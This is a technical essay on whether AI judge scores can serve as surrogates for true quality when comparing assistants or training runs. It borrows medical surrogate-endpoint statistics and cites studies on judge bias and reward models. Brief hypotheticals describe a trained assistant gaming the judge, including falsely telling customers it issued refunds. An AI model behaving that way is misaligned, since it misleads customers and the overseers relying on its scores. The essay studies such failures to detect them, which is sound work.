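A true gain of 2.0 points has become a measured loss of 0.25. In general,

measured effect = 0.85 × true effect + (change in sensitivity) × p₁ − (change in specificity) × (1 − p₁)

where p₁ is the new policy's true quality. The last two terms do not depend on the number of tasks, so a larger test set only makes the wrong answer more precise. In a variant where quality rises from 60% to 61.6%, Schultzberg calculates that 1,000 tasks per arm would give the wrong sign 58% of the time. The same arithmetic for 100,000 tasks gives about 99%.

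If the developer knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between the arms, the measured loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2. Expert marks from both arms can narrow this range. Measuring the difference in sensitivity to within three points takes about 770 truly good outputs per arm, so the shop would need roughly 1,200 panel marks for each assistant, at a total cost of $24,000.

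With those marks, the developer can correct each pass rate using a formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges:

true quality = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction recovers 63% and 65% when it uses each arm's own error rates. When it uses the old arm's rates for both arms, it gives 63.0% and 62.7%, so the estimated difference between the arms still has the wrong sign.

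Equal accuracy on both arms and the Prentice criterion are different requirements, and a judge that meets one will often fail the other. In the first table of this section, where the criterion holds, sensitivity rises from 82% on the old policy to 92% on the new one, while specificity drops from 82% to 64%. If a judge instead keeps the same sensitivity and specificity while quality improves, a larger share of its passes will be correct, and the criterion fails. Stable sensitivity and specificity seem more natural to hope for, since a judge reacts to an output that already exists, but it isn't safe to assume that either requirement holds.

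### Evidence that accuracy differs between arms

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges' sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately on two models' answers to exam questions. A value of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's, but in biology it scored 0.18 and 0.53. A second judge, Mistral Large, showed a similar gap in biology, so the gap was probably not specific to one judge. When Fiedler used a judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores, the estimated difference in one comparison was confidently negative although the true difference was positive.

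Crayton's study shows how such differences can distort a reported effect. On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had agreed with those labels on 92% of answers in the earlier sample. For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried to correct the effect using error rates from 48 answers per prompt, but the corrected effect had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to be useful. Crayton compared prompts instead of policies, and the reference labels came from a model, but the same arithmetic applies to policies.

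Human and model authors differ more than two policies do, and this difference also affects judges. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether a model judge could replace a human reviewer. Each of 45 exam solutions received blind grades from three reviewers in a pool of five. The judge can replace a reviewer if it comes about as close to the other reviewers' grades as that reviewer does, with an allowance of 15 percentage points in the judge's favour. It passes if it can replace at least half the reviewers. These are the results for the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini.

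| | Human-written solutions (30) | Model-written solutions (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers the judge could replace | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Correlation with the reviewers' mean grade | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average size of error, out of 100 points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Average of judge's grade minus reviewers' | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The samples are small, and a judge fails this test by default when there are too few solutions to show that it is good enough. Each reviewer had only about nine model-written solutions, so some of the drop from three to zero may reflect sample size. But the other agreement figures also fell, which suggests that model-written solutions really are harder for the judge to grade. Nagl and colleagues describe even the pass on human-written solutions as promising, not established.

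The last row of the table matters most for a comparison of averages, and GPT-5.4-mini did well on it. Its errors were larger on model-written work but did not clearly favour people or models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of five other judges, graded human-written solutions 6.8 points higher than the reviewers did and model-written ones 18.2 points higher. Using it to compare people with models would have given the models an advantage of about 11 points.

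### Do judges favour their own outputs?

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is one reason accuracy could differ by arm. It would concern the shop if the new assistant ran on the same model as the judge and the old one did not.

Recent findings on self-preference conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Detailed criteria may not help much either, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias in judges that graded against rubrics. It was stronger when a judge recognised an output as its own. On a coding benchmark, self-preference persisted among outputs of similar predictability, which counts against the proposed explanation that judges simply prefer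 text they find predictable.

Other researchers think ordinary error explains much of judges' self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a hard problem may write a wrong answer and then approve it, but it might just as readily approve another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts self-preference only to the extent that a judge favours its own answers more than similarly poor answers from a model of similar ability. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that judges' apparent favouritism towards their own model family disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error in each case. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answers to keep writing style and quality from affecting the comparison. Self-preference vanished when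 the judges did not know who had made each choice. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true.

For someone comparing two policies, this dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Hiding names should remove the effect of labels, but it evidently does little about whatever drove the medical result. The distortion is the same size whether favouritism or difficulty causes it, and expert marks from both arms will measure it.

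### Calibrate, audit, then reuse or refuse

Causal Judge Evaluation, the method of Landesberg and Narayan, addresses these concerns with a four-step routine that is practical for a team to repeat.

1. **Calibrate on the old policy.** Experts label a random sample of the old policy's outputs. The team fits a curve that converts each judge score into an expected label. The curve may never fall as the score rises, and its average must match the average label. It can also take account of the length of the response, since judges often favour long ones.
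2. **Score the new policy.** The new policy answers the tasks, the judge scores every output, and the team averages the converted scores.
3. **Audit the new policy.** Experts label perhaps 50 to 200 of its outputs. For each one, the team subtracts the converted score from the label, and it tests whether the average of these residuals is zero.
4. **Reuse or refuse.** If the audit finds no bias, the team reports the estimate. If it does, the team recalibrates with labels from the new policy or declines to report an absolute level of quality.

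In the first worked example, the old policy's labels convert a pass to 0.90 and a fail to 0.30, and the new policy's estimated quality is 78%. Suppose its true quality is 70%, as in the second case. An audit of 200 outputs would find an average residual of about −8 points, with a margin of about ±6, and would probably catch the error. With 50 outputs, the margin would be about ±11, and the audit would quite likely miss the error. Even when the calibration is sound, a margin of ±2 points requires about 1,100 labels for pass-or-fail marks like these. The recommended sample can therefore catch bad failures but is too small to certify a two-point gain.

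Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered each prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt, used for calibration
- The same model and prompt with a different random seed
- The same model with a different prompt
- The larger Llama 3.1 405B
- A policy instructed to give poor and confusing answers

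GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 took the experts' place.

Calibration improved estimates of each policy's absolute quality more than it improved the ranking of policies. It cut the typical error in those estimates by 72%. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, but they did so about 95% of the time once scores were calibrated and the intervals allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve. Raw scores put 91% of pairs of policies in the right order, while calibrated scores that also used response length averaged 94%. With 5% of outputs labelled, the calibrated scores reached 99%, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad policy, which should be easy to rank.

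The audit found no significant bias for the second seed, the new prompt or the larger model. The deliberately bad policy failed because the calibrated judge had overrated its answers by an average of 31 points out of 100 (a residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the method did not report its level. This is a useful demonstration, but a bias that large is much easier to detect than the three-point loss of sensitivity in Schultzberg's example. A separate test on programming tasks was closer to a realistic failure. GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, unit tests provided the ground truth, and the audit found a residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006).

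The audit requires less than Prentice's criterion because only the average residual must be zero. A judge that overrates replies about deliveries and underrates replies about refunds could therefore pass. When such errors matter, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range, which takes more labels.

Calibration can also mislead when quality changes a lot between policies. The curve gives the average quality of the old policy's outputs at each score, which depends partly on how many of its outputs were good. In one experiment, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on samples in which 30% or 70% of cases were positive, while about 51% of the test data was positive. The calibrated estimates were off by 14 points, toward the calibration sample's rate. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity stayed within one point, but when the two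 samples had the same share of positives, its intervals were nine times as wide as calibration's.

The same bias affects small gains. In Schultzberg's example with equal accuracy on both arms, a curve fitted to the old policy would estimate the 2.0-point gain as 1.4 points, and an audit of 200 replies would almost certainly miss the difference. The shop can reduce this bias by adding the audit's average residual to its estimate, but this widens the interval. It would also have to pay $2,000 for a new audit of 200 panel marks for each new assistant.

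## Test one judge across many training changes

An audit of the new assistant covers only that assistant. To act on the small judge's score for the next assistant without new panel marks, the shop has to know how the judge's measured gains compared with real gains across many earlier changes. Medical statisticians reached the same conclusion about surrogate endpoints in the late 1990s.

### From one trial to many

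Single trials are usually too small to verify Prentice's criterion. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) adds that the method relied on a difficult-to-check assumption about how the effects on surrogate and outcome are related.

The relative effect, which Buyse and Molenberghs proposed in 1998, illustrates the second problem. It is the effect on the outcome divided by the effect on the surrogate. In the first worked example of the previous section, the pass rate rose by 20 points and quality by 12, so the relative effect is 0.6. If that ratio always held, a later gain of 10 points in the pass rate would mean a gain of 6 points in quality. But we can't tell whether the ratio is stable from a single comparison.

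Daniels and Hughes published a Bayesian model for many trials in 1997. In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a joint model of surrogate and outcome across trials. Weir and Taylor report that the joint model required heavy computation, so a simpler two-stage version was preferable.

In the first stage, the analyst estimates two effects in each trial: τ_S, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and τ_Y, its effect on the outcome. In the second stage, each trial becomes a single point, and the analyst fits a line through the points:

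τ_Y = c + k × τ_S + e

The constants c and k are the same for all trials, and e is the part of a trial's effect that the line does not account for. The method yields two measures of fit. The individual-level R² is the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that the surrogate accounts for, after allowing for the trial and the arm. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in τ_Y across trials that the line accounts for. A trial-level R² of 1 would mean that the effect on the surrogate exactly determines the effect on the outcome.

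Suppose the shop has six earlier training runs for which both the small judge and the panel scored the old and new assistants.

| Run | Gain according to the judge (points) | Gain according to the panel (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.7 |

If we ignore sampling error, the best-fitting line across runs is τ_Y = −0.36 + 0.53 × τ_S, with an R² of 0.79. Each additional point of gain in the judge's scores has gone with about half a point in the panel's marks.

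The shop can't tell from R² which gains to accept. Sofeu and Rondeau relay two complaints about R², that no value is an obvious cutoff for a good enough surrogate and that, unless R² is exactly 1, some doubt about the next trial remains however many patients it enrols. Burzykowski and Buyse answered these complaints in 2006 with the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the outcome. The analyst draws a 95% prediction interval around the line and finds the point where the interval stops including zero. For the shop, that point is a judged gain of 3.9 points, where the predicted panel gain is 1.7 points, plus or minus 1.7.

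The shop's latest run had a judged gain of eight points, which is outside the range of the six earlier runs. Extending the line to eight points gives a predicted panel gain of between 1.5 and 6.3 points, but in the hypothetical marks given earlier, the panel found no gain. A threshold is reliable only if the next run resembles the previous ones.

### Why one kind of surrogacy does not imply the other

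Schultzberg uses two constructed cases to prove that a surrogate can be valid at one level, unit or trial, but not the other. The first case has four equally likely kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Effect on the score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each change, a user's outcome depends only on the user's score and on chance, so the Prentice criterion holds. Across changes, gains of one point and gains of two points are each followed by harm half the time, so the score is useless for deciding what to release.

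In the second construction, each change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, but chance moves them independently from one user to the next. Among users in the same arm, the score therefore doesn't predict the outcome. The Prentice criterion fails because the arm still predicts the outcome once the score is known. A judge like this would be unusual in practice. The first construction is more worrying because something close to it has happened in medicine.

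*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why a surrogate can predict patients' survival even when treatment effects on the surrogate predict little about treatment effects on survival. The treatment may affect survival by another route, such as a lethal side effect. Patients with milder disease may do well on both measures whatever treatment they get. Doctors also react to the surrogate, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important reason. If patients who respond poorly to a first drug then receive more aggressive treatment, patients given a worse first drug may survive as long as those given a better one.

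The shop could easily cause this third problem itself. If it sends every reply that the judge marks unresolved to a human agent, the assistant with the lower score gets more human help. The two assistants may then differ little in repeat contacts, even if the judge is right about every reply.

### A strong predictor for patients that failed across trials

Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If no invasive cancer remains in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery, the patient has had a pathological complete response. Doctors can assess this within months, whereas measuring survival takes years, so it is an attractive surrogate.

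The FDA set up an international group to test it, and *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. The group pooled data on 11,955 patients from 12 trials, of whom 18% had a complete response. Those patients died at 0.36 times the rate of the others (95% interval 0.31 to 0.42), and they relapsed, progressed or died at 0.48 times the rate. A complete response therefore predicts a much better outcome for an individual patient.

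The group then examined treatment effects in ten randomised comparisons. The trial-level R² was 0.03 for survival without such an event (0.00 to 0.25) and 0.24 for overall survival (0.00 to 0.70). How much a treatment raised the rate of complete response barely predicted how much it delayed relapse.

The test may have been unfair. Most of the trials mixed tumour subtypes that may respond differently. Most also compared one chemotherapy with another, and complete response rates generally differed between arms by only 1 to 11 percentage points, which left too little variation to fit a line well. In the one trial that compared chemotherapy plus a targeted drug with chemotherapy alone, the rate was 35% with the drug and 15% without it, and event-free survival was also better with the drug. Cortazar and colleagues thought that trials with more uniform patients and larger effects might still reveal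 a relationship.

The surrogate was still weak in a larger set of trials. Conforti, Pala and colleagues collected 54 trials with 32,611 patients in *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint* (2021), including a dozen trials of targeted drugs of the same type. The R² was 0.14 for disease-free survival and 0.08 for overall survival, and it was similarly low in every subgroup they examined. Under the reporting guidelines they used, 0.7 or more is strong and under 0.5 is weak.

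Conforti and colleagues estimated a surrogate threshold effect of 5.19 for disease-free survival, meaning that a new treatment would have to multiply the rate of complete response by 5.19 before one could predict a benefit. The largest ratio in any of the 54 trials was 3.0. A ratio of 5.19 is impossible when more than about 19% of control patients respond, since it would take the rate above 100%. The researchers could not estimate a threshold for overall survival.

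The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval but still requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Doctors can also use complete response to decide which patients need more treatment after surgery. Similarly, a judge may be good enough to pick out the replies that a person should look at but no help in choosing between two assistants.

### Progression-free survival, and how much the answer varies

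In advanced cancer the usual surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Its trial-level R² with overall survival varies a lot between settings. The table gives two colorectal cancer results that Buyse and colleagues cite, and one for soft tissue sarcoma from *Surrogacy of intermediate endpoints for overall survival in randomized controlled trials*. The last row shows a success from Buyse and colleagues' own work, in which the surrogate is survival without recurrence after surgery.

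| Setting | Surrogate | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer, 10 older trials | Progression-free survival | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Colorectal cancer, 22 trials, later analysis | Progression-free survival | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
| Advanced soft tissue sarcoma | Progression-free survival | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.79) |
| Early HER2-positive breast cancer, 8 trials | Disease-free survival | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

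The weakening of progression-free survival as a surrogate in colorectal cancer is the most useful result here for anyone who validates judges. It was a reasonable surrogate while patients whose cancer had progressed had few other drugs to try. Once they had more, what happened after progression mattered more, and the first drug's effect on progression became a poorer guide to survival, even though the surrogate's definition had not changed.

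The surrogate could halve the length of a trial in early HER2-positive breast cancer, where it takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

*The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (2015) reviews 65 trial-level correlations between surrogates and survival in cancer, and a minority of them are high. Thirty-four were 0.7 or lower (an R² of at most 0.49), and only 15 reached 0.85 (an R² of 0.72).

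Researchers have nevertheless declared surrogates valid on weak evidence. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, found 91 studies of this surrogate. Of the 47 that declared it valid, 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative support. This mistake has affected drug approval. Belin and colleagues recall that bevacizumab won accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 based on progression-free survival, and lost it in 2011 after further trials found a smaller effect on progression than expected and no effect on overall survival.

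### How noise hides a good judge

The example of the shop's six runs ignored sampling error. Real estimates of both effects are noisy, and the noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg works through this problem for a support assistant much like the shop's, with a log of 200 past changes. The estimate of each change's effect on the test score has a standard error of 1 percentage point. The estimate of its effect on the rate at which customers' problems are resolved comes from a trial on users and has a standard error of 0.3.

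| | Effect on the score | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect (points) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance from sampling error | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance the team observes | 5 | 0.18 |

The true R² is 0.6, which corresponds to a covariance of 0.465 between the two true effects. If the sampling errors are independent of each other, they add to the variances and leave the covariance alone. The team therefore observes

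R² = 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

when the true value is

R² = 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

A team that plotted its past launches and found an R² of 0.24 might discard a useful judge. It can correct the estimate by subtracting the sampling variances, which it knows from its standard errors, before calculating R². In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both measures, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one averaged 0.53. Individual corrected estimates were still off by about 0.17 on average.

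The same quantities give the threshold. For a new change with a measured gain of x points, the predicted effect on the outcome is

0.05 + (0.465 / 5) × (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of √(0.09 − 0.465² / 5) = 0.216. The observed variance of 5 appears here, and not the true variance of 4, because the new gain is itself a noisy measurement. For the risk of a zero or negative effect to be 10%, the prediction must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. Solving for x gives 2.94.

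The team releases a change if its measured gain is at least 2.94 points, drops it if its measured loss is at least 3.02 points, and otherwise tests it in a trial on users. The team can decide on about a fifth of changes from the score alone, releasing 14% and dropping 6%. A change exactly at the release threshold has a 10% risk of failing to help. The risk is lower for larger gains and averages about 5% across all changes released this way.

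| True R² | Gain needed at 10% risk (points) | Changes released on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27% |

Even with an excellent judge, more than half of the changes still have to be tested on users. A more precise score also helps. The threshold falls from 2.94 to 2.36 with a standard error of 0.5 points, and rises to 5.18 with a standard error of 2 points. A larger set of test tasks can make up for a noisy measurement of the new change, but a longer log of past changes can't.

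The calculation assumes that effects follow a normal distribution, and it can badly understate the failure rate when a class of changes contains an unidentified subgroup. Schultzberg simulated a class in which one change in five came from such a subgroup, with a weaker link between score and outcome. The estimate of R² was about right for the mixture, but 26% of the released changes failed to help, compared with the expected 10%.

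### A test on real headlines

Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a website that tried out competing headlines on its readers and counted clicks. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get. He tested whether a change that raised this rating also raised the share of readers who clicked.

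The changes' effects on the judge's score hardly predicted their effects on users, with a corrected R² of 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low figure, because both effects were measured precisely enough for the uncorrected R² to be about 68% of the true one. The threshold at 10% risk was a gain of 134 points on a scale that only goes up to 100, so the rule accepted none of the 183 changes and sent them all to a trial on users.

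The judge rated clarity, and a headline that withholds the point may well get more clicks than a clear one. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done much better, so this result isn't evidence that model judges predict clicks poorly. It does show that a score with no demonstrated link to the outcome fails under this method, however precise the score is. The same judge could have done very well on a check of whether its clarity ratings matched people's.

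### Does an accurate judge train a better policy?

Developers rarely have a log of past training runs with outcomes. They usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the same order as the reference labels. Several groups have asked whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained policies against different reward models in a synthetic setting and found a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, and how well accuracy predicted policy quality depended considerably on how accuracy was measured.

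A likely reason is that benchmarks test reward models on other models' answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Its benchmark accuracy may be a poor guide to how accurately it scores those responses.

How well a benchmark predicts results also depends on how the judge's score is used. In best-of-n selection, a policy writes n answers to a prompt and the judge picks one, with no further training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, predicted results in this setting well. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, results also depended on the training setup, and the paper describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good results. It advises developers to adapt the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model to their own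 training instead of just downloading the model.

Results are less encouraging when the judge has to reflect individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with rankings based on the results of using those models in best-of-n sampling and PPO. The best benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, while the other two had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The best benchmark scored much higher, at 0.92 out of 1, on a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking.

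The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the result. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive to do routinely. They did it once, training policies with a range of reward models and having people on a large public platform compare the results. They then looked for cheaper measurements that would have predicted those human preferences, using 12 metrics in 12 domains. A surrogate should be validated this way, by first measuring the outcome it is meant to predict.

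All of these studies compare judges with one another. Each reward model is one point, with its accuracy on one axis and the quality of its policy on the other. This helps a developer choose a judge, but the shop has already chosen one. It needs to know whether an eight-point gain in that judge's score is real, which requires using the same judge to score many training changes.

### Why a decent correlation can pick poor answers

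*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a judge can agree with reference labels overall but still fail to pick the best answer. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept.

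He then let the judge choose the best of the four answers to each prompt. It found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. It captured 21% of the possible gain in average quality over random choice. For example, if random choice gave an average quality of 0.70 and perfect choice 0.80, this judge would reach 0.721.

This happens because scores vary more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and some get poor ones, and the judge and the reference labels largely agree on which are which. Easy prompts therefore raise the overall correlation, as mild disease does in a cancer trial. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, which contributes about 0.27 × √(0.26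 × 0.19) = 0.06 to the overall 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about prompts, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt.

Frequent ties made matters worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of the pairs from the same prompt. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge's choices achieved 61% of the possible gain, up from 21%. These figures are for choices between two answers, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad one. In stricter tests with four answers, direct comparison did not always help.

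Landesberg did not train any policies, but his result probably matters for training. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues use subtracts the average score for each prompt, which removes the judge's information about which prompts are hard. The policy then learns only from the differences between answers to the same prompt, where this judge was weak. A developer who reports a correlation should at least also report it within prompts.

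### Few runs, mixed runs and small runs

Hardly any laboratory has a hundred comparable training runs with the outcome measured for each. Medical researchers have managed with fewer, as the table of cancer results shows, but small collections give imprecise estimates. By the usual approximation, the shop's R² of 0.79 from six runs has a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.98. The same R² would have an interval of 0.54 to 0.91 with 20 runs and 0.70 to 0.85 with 100. These intervals don't account for noise in the effects.

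A hundred past changes do not remove the problem either. Schultzberg simulated teams that estimated their threshold from past changes and aimed for a 5% risk that a release would fail to help. On average, about 3% of releases failed to help, but the rate exceeded 5% for 20% of the teams with 100 past changes and 6% of those with 400. The highest rate was 17%. A team with few past changes can aim for a lower risk than it needs, or send more changes to a trial.

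When trials are scarce, medical statisticians sometimes treat the hospitals within one large trial as separate units. The shop could similarly split a run into groups of tasks and compare the judge's gain with the panel's gain in each. This takes little extra work and may reveal a group where the judge fails. However, every group comes from the same training run, so the shop cannot use the comparison to estimate how much the relationship between the two gains varies between runs.

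Another temptation is to fill the log with whatever changes are to hand. Suppose prompt edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and model swaps raise both by 3. Within each class the two effects vary independently, with a variance of 1, so the score predicts nothing about the next prompt edit or the next model swap. Pooled together, each variance is 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance is 9, so

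R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

All of the apparent relationship comes from the difference between the classes. In a more realistic simulation, Schultzberg pooled one class with an R² of 0.72 and another with 0.02. A threshold set from the pooled data for a 5% risk released about a tenth of the changes in the weaker class, and 10.6% of those failed to help. A threshold for that class alone would have been 13.5 points and sent every change to a trial. He suggests testing whether the slope is the same in each class, and whether the line predicts changes left out of the fit.

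The log can also mislead because of which changes it includes. Many teams try a change on users only if it has passed some offline check, so the log lacks the changes with poor scores. This can make the relationship look stronger than it is, rather than weaker as one would expect, because the correction subtracts the full sampling variance from a range of scores that the check has already narrowed. In Schultzberg's example, the correction turned a true R² of 0.6 into an apparent 1. He gives a repair, but it requires the team to know what the old check was.

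A similar error arises if the score and the outcome come from the same conversations, because chance then pushes both in the same direction. When the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 looked like 0.98. The shop should therefore have the judge and the panel mark separate random samples of replies when it estimates effects for the log. It still needs both to mark the same replies when it measures the judge's error rates in each arm.

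A laboratory might get enough data by training many small policies against the judge, having experts mark the answers from each one, and applying the resulting threshold to its large policies. Whether the threshold would hold for large policies seems to be an open question. A small policy may never learn to write the kind of wrong answer that fools the judge. *RewardBench 2* found a dependence on training setup, which is a reason for caution even at a single scale. The history of progression-free survival in colorectal cancer also shows that a relationship can be real and still not carry over to new conditions.

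The safest course is to treat small runs as a separate class and use them to make predictions that can be tested on large runs. The shop would fit its line to the small runs, record a prediction interval for each of the next few full-size runs, and then pay the panel to mark those runs. Three results inside their intervals would be mild support, since wide intervals are easy to hit. One result far outside its interval would be reason enough not to use the threshold on large runs.

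## Look for ways a better score can accompany a worse outcome

A log of past training runs contains only the kinds of harm that those runs caused. If the shop's assistant learns a new way to earn a pass without solving the problem during the next run, the line fitted to earlier runs won't predict the resulting harm. Before training, the shop should ask how the score could rise while the outcome gets worse.

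In a variation on the first worked example of the Prentice criterion, the pass rate still rises from 60% to 80%, but the expert marks are now as follows:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 60% | 80% |
| Truly good, among passed outputs | 90% | 70% |
| Truly good, among failed outputs | 30% | 20% |
| Truly good, overall | 66% | 60% |

In both arms, a passed output is much more likely to be good than a failed one. In an example of the surrogate paradox, the new policy passes more often, but its quality is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 60%, six points lower than before.

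The extra passes alone would have added 12 points, as they did in the first example. But outputs with the same verdict are now worse, which subtracts 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 10 = 18 points and leaves a net loss of 6. An average drop of 12 points in quality at a given verdict would have been enough to cancel the gain.

Pooling the two arms would hide the problem. With equal numbers of outputs from each arm, 79% of the outputs the judge passes are good, compared with 27% of those it fails, and the judge agrees with the experts 77% of the time.

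*Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes a trial with the same pattern. The Normal Hematocrit Trial compared a standard and a high dose of Epogen, a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells, in 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease. Hematocrit is the share of the blood made up of red cells. In both groups, patients with a higher hematocrit were less likely to die. The high dose raised hematocrit, but 38 more patients on that dose died or had a heart attack, a 30% increase in the rate. Part of the reason was probably blood clots, which hematocrit does not measure.

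### Three routes to the paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the paradox its formal definition. With Z, S and Y standing for the arm, the surrogate and the outcome as before, and higher values better, the paradox occurs when

effect of Z on S > 0, effect of S on Y > 0, but effect of Z on Y < 0

They showed that the surrogate paradox can occur even when a surrogate meets several of the formal criteria then in use. Their definition requires the surrogate to influence the outcome. A judge's score does not do this, so for judges the requirement has to be a looser one, that higher scores go with better outputs. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the paradox in this looser way for drugs too.

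The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise in 2013. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists them as questions for anyone considering a new surrogate.

A treatment may harm patients in a way that bypasses the surrogate, as the high dose of Epogen apparently did. The shop's new assistant would cause similar harm if it learned to tell customers it had issued a refund when it hadn't. The small judge never reads the order history, so it would pass these replies, and the customers would write in again.

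Might the surrogate go with good outcomes only because something else causes both? Suppose the judge's score S follows the length of an explanation, and that assistants write longer explanations when they have understood the problem. Let U be that understanding, and suppose training adds one point of length:

S = Z + U

Y = 2U − 0.5S

Length itself does harm here, because customers stop reading. Within either arm, though, each extra point of score goes with a 1.5-point better outcome, because longer replies come from better understanding. Training raises the score by one point without changing understanding, which lowers the outcome by half a point. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) makes a milder point with a similar pair of equations, S = Z + U and Y = S + U. In that example, the surrogate does improve the outcome and the treatment acts only through it, but predicting the new arm's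 outcome from the old arm's data gives a gain of two points when the actual gain is one.

This second route deserves particular attention with judges, because a judge's score and quality go together only through such shared causes.

The people whose surrogate improves may not be the same people whose outcome depends on it. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with invented figures for a drug against irregular heartbeats. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces those figures.

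| | Group A (30% of patients) | Group B (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular beats suppressed, without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Irregular beats suppressed, with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Good outcome if not suppressed | 0% | 98% |
| Good outcome if suppressed | 98% | 99% |

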